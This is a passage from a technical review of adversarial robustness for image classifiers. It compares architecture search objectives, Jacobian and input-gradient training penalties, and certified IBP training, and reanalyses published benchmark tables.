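The two papers also tested different DSRNA networks. Ou and colleagues' version has 2.0 million parameters, compared with 3.4 million for P-DARTS and 3.5 million for the networks in Hosseini and colleagues' paper. Qian and colleagues' version has 3.5 million. Size could explain part of the deficit in the first test, since Jung and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more robust in the search space they studied. It does not explain all of it, because the 2.0-million-parameter DSRNA network still beat ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. Neither paper specifies whether its DSRNA architecture came from the certified-bound search, the Jacobian search or the combined one. The re-tests are therefore evidence about whether DSRNA architectures are robust, but not about which of the two objectives produces better architectures.

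### An odd result under the Carlini–Wagner attack

Qian and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner test casts doubt on their otherwise favorable result for DSRNA. The DSRNA network scores 38.92% under that attack, about ten points below its AutoAttack figure. Qian and colleagues state that all their attacks kept to an ℓ∞ budget, and they give 8/255 for AutoAttack. If Carlini–Wagner had the same budget, it broke images that all four attacks in AutoAttack had missed, amounting to at least 9.9% of the test set.

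An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the lower of the two figures is the safer estimate. On the lower figures, DSRNA's lead over P-DARTS shrinks from 11.6 points to 1.7, and DARTS (39.98%) and ResNet-18 (42.48%) both move ahead of DSRNA. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DSRNA has 74.41% under AutoAttack and 40.50% under Carlini–Wagner. A gap of 34 points makes it more likely that the Carlini–Wagner attack exceeded the budget than that AutoAttack failed so badly. If so, the AutoAttack results remain valid. In those results, DSRNA is ahead of both DARTS and PC-DARTS on all four image sets that Qian and colleagues used, by between 1.1 and 11.3 points, but AdvRush beats DSRNA on three of the four.

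Some findings do not depend on how this is resolved. In both tests, DSRNA's clean accuracy after adversarial training is about 81%, which is 1.7 to 4.4 points below P-DARTS and far below the 97% in the original paper. DSRNA also loses most or all of its lead over RobNet-free. Hosseini and colleagues had reported a lead of about nine points under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, but their RobNets were trained differently. When both architectures are adversarially trained, DSRNA leads by 0.8 points in one test and trails by 3.7 in the other.

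Ou and colleagues selected DSARA by its loss under attack, and it has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in their table, at 52.66%. But it needs 1.27 billion operations per image, nearly four times as many as their DSRNA network, and much of its advantage comes from a new layout. DSARA uses one kind of cell early in the network and another kind late, and it does not double the number of filters at the second reduction in image size. When the early kind of cell is used throughout and the filters are doubled as usual, accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from 55.87% to 51.82%, half a point above P-DARTS, so the results give only weak support for using the loss under attack to guide the search.

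### The Jacobian norm as a ranking of 6,466 architectures

One way to test a search objective is to rank every architecture in a search space by it and compare that ranking with the ranking by accuracy under attack. This is more informative than retraining a few winners, which gives noisy results. Jung and colleagues ran this test on the Jacobian norm, using their 6,466 ordinarily trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a search space whose cells have six connections with five possible operations on each.

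Jung and colleagues estimated each network's average Jacobian Frobenius norm before and after training, using Hoffman and colleagues' random projection on ten batches of 256 images. They then attacked the trained networks and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' rankings by Jacobian norm and by attack results. This correlation is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

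The Jacobian norm correlated well with accuracy under FGSM, and under the other attacks when the budget was small. At larger budgets the correlation broke down, especially under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature, behaved much the same way.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Suppose two networks both have a margin of 1 at some image. The first loses margin at a constant rate of 20 per unit of change to the image. The second loses it at a rate of 10 until the change reaches 0.01, and at a rate of 100 after that. Ranking the networks by slope at the image puts the second ahead. That ranking is correct at a budget of 1/255, where the margins are 0.92 and 0.96. At 8/255, the first network still has a margin of 0.37, but the second has a margin of −1.24 and misclassifies the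 image.

The choice of norm is a less convincing explanation. All of Jung and colleagues' attacks had ℓ∞ budgets, for which the Jacobian's Frobenius norm is the wrong first-order measure, but the norm still predicted the results of one of those attacks, FGSM, well.

A more mundane explanation is that ordinary training leaves hardly any robustness to rank at large budgets. APGD at 1/255 cuts the accuracy of one network, which has nearly the best clean accuracy in the space, from 94.65% to 18.74%. At 8/255, most of these networks probably score close to zero, so their ranking would depend on a few images. The poor correlation at that budget may therefore be due to the training at least as much as to any weakness of the Jacobian norm as a predictor.

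### How far a search on a weak attack gets

Jung and colleagues also ran standard search algorithms on their data. The best was local search, which repeatedly changes one operation in a cell and keeps changes that help. They used it to maximise either clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy at 1/255. Each run examined at most 300 architectures, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

| CIFAR-10, budget 1/255, % correct | Search on clean accuracy | Search on FGSM accuracy | Best in the space | Share of the possible gain |
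|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.65 | 93.86 | 94.68 | none |
| FGSM | 63.95 | 69.10 | 69.24 | 97% |
| PGD | 41.17 | 48.27 | 58.85 | 40% |
| APGD | 18.74 | 23.18 | 54.02 | 13% |
| Square Attack | 69.59 | 69.47 | 73.61 | none |

The last column is the improvement from searching on FGSM accuracy divided by the largest improvement available. The search found almost the best possible architecture for FGSM, with a loss of 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Under APGD at the same budget, it achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement. The best figure in each row is for that attack alone, so the architecture with 54.02% under APGD may well be worse on clean images.

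FGSM and the Jacobian norm are both limited because they use derivatives only at the original image. A search on the norm would probably run into the same problem, though this table includes no direct test of that.

Ordinary training also undermines the usual practice of searching for an architecture on a small dataset and reusing it on a large one. Jung and colleagues found that architecture rankings under FGSM agreed across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, while rankings under the multi-step attacks had near-zero or negative correlations between datasets.

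### Fifteen cheap measures, and two meanings of "Jacobian"

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether a combination of quickly computed measures could predict what a single measure cannot. They used 15 measures for the same 6,466 architectures. Most need a single forward and backward pass through an untrained network, and others are simpler, such as the number of parameters. They trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on all 15 measures for 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest.

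They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictor explains. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. Every attack had a budget of 1/255. The last two columns show the scores for predictions made using only the measure that the forest had relied on most.

| CIFAR-10 | R², all 15 measures | Most important measure | R², that measure alone |
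|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.97 | jacov | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | snip | 0.41 |
| PGD | 0.65 | jacov | −0.31 |
| APGD | 0.66 | jacov | 0.002 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | snip | 0.16 |

Clean accuracy is easy to predict from one measure, but accuracy under APGD is harder to predict this way. The 0.002 is for the measure that the forest ranked first. Another measure might do better alone, because importance scores are unreliable when measures overlap, as these do. The figure is also specific to CIFAR-10. For APGD on the reduced ImageNet, jacov alone reached 0.64 and all 15 measures together reached 0.87.

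It would be easy to read this table as a verdict on the Jacobian norm, but jacov is a different quantity. It compares the Jacobians of different images in a batch by computing how strongly they correlate. The score is high when the untrained network responds to each image in its own way, which suggests that it will learn to tell them apart. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the Jacobian norm ten times larger and leaves those correlations, and so jacov, unchanged. (The measure snip estimates how much the loss would change if individual weights were removed, so it is not about sensitivity to the input at all.)

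The 15 measures also included the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, but it was never the most important one across three datasets and nine prediction targets. Lukasik and colleagues' conclusion that Jacobian-based measures are the most informative therefore rests on jacov and a related score called nwot, and does not support the norm that Hosseini and colleagues used. The results are at most weak evidence against that norm, because these measures describe untrained networks, while a differentiable search computes the norm on weights that are being trained.

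An R² of 0.66 also overstates what a search could achieve with these measures. Lukasik and colleagues needed the accuracies under attack of about 5,170 trained networks to fit the forest, and a search that already had those accuracies would have little need for a predictor.

### The ranking after adversarial training

All of these correlations describe normally trained networks, which few people would deploy against an attacker. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, therefore retrained all 6,466 architectures on seven-step PGD examples at 8/255, using three datasets and three random seeds. The whole project took about 107,000 GPU-hours. They compared their CIFAR-10 rankings with Jung and colleagues' using Spearman's rank correlation.

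| Measure used to rank the architectures | Correlation with PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy at 8/255, ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255, ordinary training | 0.382 |

Ordinary clean accuracy is therefore a much better guide to which architectures will be robust after adversarial training than the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under PGD attack. This fits the explanation that PGD leaves those networks with too little accuracy to rank them reliably. It may also help explain why P-DARTS, which was chosen only for clean accuracy, did so well in Ou and colleagues' test, but it does not explain Qian and colleagues' result.

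A correlation of 0.985 over a whole search space can occur even if the rankings of the best architectures disagree, since most of the correlation comes from the difference between bad architectures and decent ones. Wu and colleagues observe more disagreement among the best architectures, but it makes very little difference in practice. Local search on clean accuracy found architectures averaging 47.8% under PGD at 8/255, and local search on PGD accuracy found ones averaging 48.1%. The architecture with the best average accuracy under attack in the entire space has 48.2%. Searching explicitly for robustness therefore raised PGD accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2.

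This result considerably weakens the case for robustness terms in a search, whether they use Jacobians or bounds. If searching on the loss under attack itself gains only 0.3 points over searching on clean accuracy, a proxy for that loss is unlikely to add much more. But the result comes from one small search space, NAS-Bench-201, which has a fixed outer layout. Ou and colleagues' layout changes, which no search in that space could have found, raised accuracy under PGD by about four points. Hosseini and colleagues also trained their final networks with a Jacobian penalty instead of adversarial training, and architectures might rank differently under that kind of training.

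*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses an evolutionary algorithm to design robust networks, objects to this whole approach on the grounds that adversarial training makes it hard to isolate what the architecture contributes. That is a good reason to study architectures under ordinary training if the aim is to understand them. But the relevant ranking for deployment is the one after whatever training the final network will get.

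Wu and colleagues used their benchmark to test one family of scores that take little compute, those based on the neural tangent kernel. These scores also come from a Jacobian, but its derivatives are with respect to the weights rather than the input, so they do not measure sensitivity to altered images. Scores computed on attacked images correlated more strongly with accuracy after adversarial training than scores computed on clean ones. The input Jacobian has not yet had a comparable test on adversarially trained networks. It might predict their PGD accuracy reasonably well, since it correlates strongly with FGSM accuracy after ordinary training, which in turn correlates strongly with PGD accuracy after adversarial training. These two correlations do not guarantee that it will, however, and clean accuracy is already a usable predictor.

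### Certified bounds as a ranking signal

None of these three studies of NAS-Bench-201 ranks the architectures by a certified bound, so the bound has no record as a predictor to compare with the Jacobian norm's mixed one. The evidence for the bound as a search signal comes from Hosseini and colleagues' own experiments and from the two re-tests, which may not have used the architecture that the bound selected.

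The most similar later search is REASON. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, reports that REASON scores candidates by CLEVER, a robustness measure that does not depend on any particular attack. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope around an image by extrapolating from sampled gradients, then divides the margin by that slope, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate. Because the slope is only an estimate, the result is not a certified bound. RACL is also based partly on the theory of certificates. According to Ou and colleagues, it represents the Lipschitz constant by the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which it approximates by power iteration. Its architecture reached 48.59% and 47.64% under AutoAttack in the two re-tests, about the same as RobNet-free, which came from a search based on attacks.

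The missing experiment would take little computation with IBP. The bounds need about two forward passes per image, far less computation than the 100-step APGD attacks that Jung and colleagues ran at several budgets on every network. But with full linear relaxation, certifying 100 images on each of 6,466 architectures would take about 112 days on one processor, assuming the 15 seconds per image that Boopathy and colleagues needed for a small network.

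IBP may rank ordinarily trained networks poorly if it keeps the bias towards shallow designs that it has on untrained ones. Within NAS-Bench-201, that bias would favour cells with few convolutions in sequence. Yet Jung and colleagues found that most of the 20 most robust cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions place them in sequence, and Wu and colleagues' ten most robust architectures use a 3×3 convolution on most connections. An IBP ranking could therefore nearly reverse the actual order of robustness. Certified training tightens the bounds and might change the IBP ranking completely, so a fair test would train every architecture with a certified loss before ranking it.

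## Training experiments with Jacobian and input-gradient penalties

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) has the best result for a gradient penalty used to train weights rather than to search for an architecture. On ImageNet, a network trained with its input-gradient penalty reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, using 63% of the computation of adversarial training, which reached 56.1% with the same network. The method needed smooth activation functions (the nonlinear units between linear layers), and the same kind of penalty failed badly on a ReLU network.

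### Double backpropagation and layer-wise penalties

Drucker and LeCun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, rather than to protect against attacks. They called it double backpropagation. One backward pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights.

Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence in 2014, but they thought it would take too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. The full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so it is small whenever they are small enough. But it can also be small when they are large, because their contributions can cancel. In Network B, the earlier example that no input can fool, the two hidden units cancel and the margin's gradient at the origin is zero. A layer-wise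 penalty would still be 6, because the squared entries of the first layer's Jacobian sum to 4 and those of the second layer's sum to 2.

Hoffman and colleagues also argue in general terms that layer-wise penalties constrain a network's capacity more than a penalty on the full Jacobian does. They cite several reports that such penalties lowered clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. Small layer Jacobians don't reliably indicate robustness either. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, measured layer Jacobian norms of at most 0.004 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had 0% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. A network trained with layer-wise and input-gradient penalties had norms of up to 0.58 and about 57% accuracy under the same attack. Layer-wise penalties are still in use, and *DREG* (2026), for example, proposes one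 for general use.

### Early experiments with the full Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained their networks normally and then continued training with a full-Jacobian penalty. On MNIST this worked slightly better than using the penalty from the start, and the approach can also make an existing network more robust. They measured robustness with the DeepFool attack. The distances below are the average ℓ2 length of the change DeepFool needed to alter the network's prediction, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length.

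| Training | MNIST, clean % | MNIST, distance | CIFAR-10, clean % | CIFAR-10, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08 | 20.7 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial | 99.03 | 22.4 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.4 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.0 | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.2 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00 | 36.3 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

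The MNIST rows slightly understate the distances for the other two penalties, because Jakubovitz and Giryes applied them from the start of training on that dataset. Applying these penalties after ordinary training instead raised the distances to 24.0 and 30.0, but the order stayed the same.

The comparison with adversarial training is much less informative because the version tested hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distance by less than 2%. On MNIST, replacing half of each training batch with DeepFool examples reduced the distance to 18.7, below that of the undefended network.

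They also tried penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer's output with respect to the image. On MNIST the distance fell to 28.2 for the second-to-last layer and 23.2 for the one before it. They suggest that the weights in later layers, which the penalty does not cover, can change to compensate. This version also takes more computation because those layers have 1,024 and 3,136 units, compared with ten logits.

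The other attacks were FGSM and JSMA. The Jacobian penalty again did best against FGSM. Against JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, it did worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the Frobenius norm, which suits small changes spread over many pixels. They did not test PGD or any gradient-free attack, and DeepFool depends on the same derivatives that the penalty suppresses.

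Hoffman and colleagues' main experiment used a small MNIST network with tanh activations, which are smooth. The Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, but most of that drop did not require it, because ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, reduced the norm to 4.6. Clean accuracy was about 99% with either penalty or neither.

They then attacked the networks with PGD, allowing changes of up to 32/255, and with Carlini–Wagner. The Jacobian penalty made the networks more robust than adversarial training did, and combining the two worked better still. However, their adversarial training used FGSM changes of random size up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The PGD attack could change each pixel by about 12 times as much, and the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is 30 times as large. Beating this baseline is weak evidence that the penalty can compete with adversarial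 training done properly.

In the appendices, Hoffman and colleagues extend the tests to larger images. On CIFAR-10, they reused the MNIST settings without tuning. In a small convolutional network with ReLUs, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 115 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack improved, but the PGD results were mixed when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. On ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example at any distance for some images. A large enough change can turn any image into one of another class, so these failures reflect a poorly tuned attack, as Hoffman and colleagues partly acknowledge.

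Their ImageNet experiment, which they call preliminary, trained ResNet-18 once at each of three penalty strengths. The penalty again improved robustness to PGD (up to 16/255) and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but it did not visibly improve robustness to random noise. They did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained one. Both this paper and Jakubovitz and Giryes' predate AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

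### The ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the input-gradient penalty with stronger attacks and a modern network. Their objective is

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. By Hölder's inequality, the term $(\varepsilon/\sigma)\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the largest increase in the linearised loss that an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can cause. With equal weights, the objective would be the linearised worst loss at 4/255. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make it 0.8 times the linearised worst loss at 6/255. The penalty is therefore a first-order substitute for adversarial training that never has to run an attack.

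The network was a base-size Swin Transformer, which processes an image in patches and uses the smooth GELU activation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained version and trained it for another 100 epochs, once with the penalty and once on three-step PGD examples at 4/255. Both runs followed nearly the same published recipe, with heavy data augmentation.

| ImageNet, % correct | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
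|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At the standard budget of 4/255, networks trained with the penalty reached 92% of the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, with slightly higher clean accuracy. This is far stronger evidence than the earlier DeepFool and FGSM results because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. However, the comparison covers only networks of equal size. A larger adversarially trained Swin network reached 59.56% robust accuracy, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test the penalty at that size.

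A training step with the penalty took 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training. These steps require 5, 2 and 8 forward or backward passes through the network, respectively. How much time the penalty saves over adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. By the same count, seven-step adversarial training would need 16 passes, and training on single-step FGSM examples would need 4, one fewer than the penalty.

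FGSM training is therefore the natural comparison for a method with similar computation, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested it on the same network. It suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57, accuracy was 52% against FGSM but below 10% against 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse over 100 epochs. Just before the collapse, the FGSM network was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalised one against ten-step PGD, so stopping early could give a similar result at that stage of training with slightly less computation.

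The gap between the penalty and adversarial training widens with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. This is what a penalty measured only at the original image should produce, as the linear approximation gets worse with distance. (The adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, and training for a smaller budget might widen the gap at 1/255.)

Measurements of the trained networks support this explanation. At the original images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks have the same average gradient length (0.31 in the ℓ2 norm, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training) and nearly the same curvature. As the input moves towards an adversarial example, the slope and curvature of the loss grow faster for the penalised network, and its average departure from linearity within the budget is more than twice as large.

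Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained with the penalty computed at adversarial images. One epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. This version needs an attack during training, so it loses the penalty's main advantage.

In another experiment, the network was rewarded when the gradient of a likely class's logit lined up with the edges in the image, without any restriction on the gradient's size. This gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.8% on clean images. It suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, although the result is far below what the penalty on gradient size achieved.

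Their CIFAR-10 test is less convincing because the adversarially trained baseline looks weak. With a variant of ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, training with the penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. The penalised network is worse on both measures than the adversarially trained ResNet-18s in Ou and colleagues' and Qian and colleagues' re-tests, which had 82.6% to 84.1% clean accuracy and about 43% under AutoAttack.

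### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

To find out why earlier studies had been so much less successful, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, smooth activations that look like a ReLU with the corner rounded off. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they briefly retrained every version, including the one with ReLUs, and then trained each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step PGD.

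| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, % correct | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack 4/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Smooth activations raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 23 percentage points when training with the penalty, but by only one or two points with adversarial training. With either smooth activation, training with the penalty achieved about 92% of the robustness of adversarial training, the same share as on the Swin network, so the result does not depend on using a transformer.

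Their explanation is that gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty, and the penalty is itself made of derivatives. The slope of a ReLU is 0 on one side of its kink and 1 on the other. A small change in the unit's bias usually leaves this slope unchanged, so the penalty's gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the kink.

In Network A, for example, the ReLU is off at the point (0.4, 0.4). Every penalty on input derivatives is zero there, and stays zero after a slight change to the ReLU's bias of −1. These penalties therefore give the optimiser no gradient for moving the kink further away, although doing so would make the network more robust. In the softplus version of Network A, the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient is 0.14 and depends on the bias, so the optimiser can reduce it by changing the bias. Lowering the bias to −1.05 reduces the norm to 0.05 and increases the true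 ℓ∞ radius from 0.225 to about 0.25.

When a ReLU is on, its slope with respect to the input equals its incoming weights. The optimiser can then reduce the penalty only by shrinking weights that the network may need for classification. If an update pushes a unit across its kink, the penalty jumps by an amount that its gradient does not reflect. These two effects could explain why clean accuracy collapsed in the ReLU network while robustness barely rose. Adversarial training mostly avoids them because it differentiates the loss at an altered image, and the loss of a ReLU network has no jumps.

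The experiment tested only one penalty strength on ReLU networks, one that worked for the smooth networks, so it does not show that penalties are useless on ReLU networks. A weaker penalty might have kept more clean accuracy. Jakubovitz and Giryes' penalty, for example, did not reduce the clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network at the strength they chose. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that even smooth networks failed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes so much early in training. Hoffman and colleagues used a non-adaptive optimiser, which may have limited how strong a penalty they could apply.

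### How much clean accuracy a stronger penalty costs

Jakubovitz and Giryes varied λ, the weight on their Jacobian penalty. (They penalise the norm and not its square, so their values of λ are not comparable with Hoffman and colleagues'.)

| λ | MNIST, clean % | MNIST, DeepFool distance | CIFAR-10, clean % | CIFAR-10, DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08 | 20.7 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 98.97 | 26.3 | 88.76 | 1.80 |
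| 0.1 | 98.44 | 34.2 | 89.16 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 96.92 | 33.5 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| 1 | 95.24 | 33.5 | 87.82 | 4.08 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance nearly tripled before clean accuracy began to fall. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 then increased the distance by a further 41% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. At λ = 5, clean accuracy fell to 81.5% and the distance fell from 4.83 to 4.60. On MNIST, this turning point came at about λ = 0.1.

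A turning point is expected because the distance to the decision boundary depends on both the margin and the slope. A moderate penalty removes slope that is unnecessary for classification. Once only useful slope is left, a stronger penalty also shrinks the margins, and may do so faster than it shrinks the slopes. Hoffman and colleagues similarly found that a penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool a network without much loss of clean accuracy, but that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more.

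These gains without a loss of clean accuracy were measured under weak attacks. On ImageNet, the penalised Swin network lost 6.4 points of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training, slightly less than adversarial training lost. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then raised the weight on the gradient term from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight on the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6. This makes the objective proportional to the linearised worst-case loss at a perturbation size of 9.3/255, up from 6/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 points, to 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. That was the highest robustness they reached by adjusting the weights, and the increase closed only a fifth of the gap to adversarial training. The rest of the gap probably remains because the penalty measures gradients only at the original images, however heavily it is weighted.

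### Does the result carry over to the full Jacobian?

The input gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it must be small if every row is small. A strong enough full-Jacobian penalty therefore also limits the quantity that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised. The argument for smooth activations applies to both penalties, because gradient descent has to differentiate a derivative in either case. These are good reasons to expect a full-Jacobian penalty to work much better on a smooth network than on one with ReLUs.

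The full Jacobian also measures how steep the logits are where the network is confident and correct, while the loss gradient is usually small there even if the logits are steep. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' measurements of an ordinary ResNet-50 seem to include such cases. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, where the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. Yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, so those small gradients did not indicate robustness.

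*ROAD* (2026) describes a related problem in training image generators with a critic, a second network that scores many parts of an image separately. A penalty on the gradient of the critic's average score can be zero because the gradients of the individual scores cancel, but a penalty on its full Jacobian includes each gradient separately.

On the other hand, penalising the full Jacobian may be excessive. For most ImageNet images, nearly all of the 1,000 classes have negligible probability. The loss gradient gives the Jacobian rows for these classes almost no weight, while the Frobenius norm counts every row equally. The network may then lose clean accuracy by flattening logits that matter little for robustness. The Frobenius norm also matches ℓ∞ attacks less closely on large images. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so the ℓ1 norm of a row can be up to 388 times its ℓ2 norm.

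The experimental evidence is mixed. Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the full-Jacobian penalty increased the DeepFool distance more than the input-gradient penalty did on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but their input-gradient penalty used the squared ℓ2 norm rather than the ℓ1 norm. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compares a penalty on one class's logit gradient with a penalty on the probability-weighted average of all the Jacobian's rows, using MNIST digits with an irrelevant block attached.

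| Training, % correct | Clean | 20-step PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.12 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on one logit's gradient | 94.56 | 21.14 |
| Penalty on the weighted average of all rows | 93.05 | 29.36 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 98.97 | 28.05 |

Yang and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient for a single label ignores features that matter to other classes. The eight-point difference under PGD supports this, but the criticism applies less to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty, since the loss gradient already combines the Jacobian rows of all classes. Clean accuracy also fell considerably. Adversarial training scored 1.3 points below the better penalty under PGD but 5.9 points above it on clean images.

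A more recent test of the full Jacobian found only small gains. Tsyganov and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. The Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under two-step PGD from 11.7% to 13.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 24.4% to 23.5%. Their own penalty, on the most influential input value, reached 14.5% under PGD. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the Frobenius penalty gained 0.5 points under PGD and theirs gained 3.2. The gains might be small because WideResNets normally use ReLU activations or because the penalties were too weak. Two steps of PGD are also too few to establish robustness.

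None of these experiments trains the same smooth network with each penalty and attacks both versions with AutoAttack, so for now the 92% figure applies only to the loss gradient. Hoffman and colleagues' random projection makes that experiment computationally feasible even with 1,000 classes.

The CIFAR-10 result also makes the original DSRNA figures harder to believe. Hosseini and colleagues' networks, trained with a Jacobian penalty, reportedly reached about 59% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 20 points more than Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised network at the same budget. The architectures and penalties differ, but selecting the architecture for robustness accounted for only about four points in Hosseini and colleagues' results. The gap is even harder to explain if DSRNA's cells use ReLUs, as DARTS cells normally do.

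## Training experiments with certified bounds

Certified training lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does, but a verifier can then prove many of the network's predictions safe. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best networks trained this way classify about 80% of clean test images correctly and are provably robust on about 64%. At 8/255, the figures are about 54% and 35%. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, certifies nearly as many images at 8/255 as any later method for training a standard ReLU network.

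### Schedules that keep the bounds under control

Starting IBP training at the full perturbation budget tends to fail because the bounds of an untrained network are far too loose. In a convolution with 64 input channels and 3×3 filters, each unit has 576 inputs, so with the usual random starting weights, IBP multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by about 27. The ReLU then roughly halves them. After four such layers, the intervals are over 30,000 times as wide as the original perturbation, and the loss mostly reflects this growth.

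The standard remedy is to raise the budget gradually. Training starts with a short warm-up on the clean loss. During the ramp-up that follows, ε rises from zero to its final value, so the network can learn to keep its intervals narrow before they have a chance to explode. The rest of the training uses the full budget and a falling learning rate. Gowal and colleagues also mixed the clean loss with the bounded one:

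$$\kappa\, L(x) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}}(x)$$

They lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 during the ramp-up, which took hundreds of epochs, and some later methods lowered it to 0.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by limiting the growth of the intervals directly. They used smaller starting weights and batch normalisation, and penalised exploding bounds and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. They also dropped the clean loss after the warm-up, which later turned out to be harmful. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) used a typical modern schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full budget.

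Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods in one codebase for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, and found that some implementations used different batch normalisation statistics for the clean loss and the robust loss. This meant the two losses were computed on slightly different networks and could not be combined properly.

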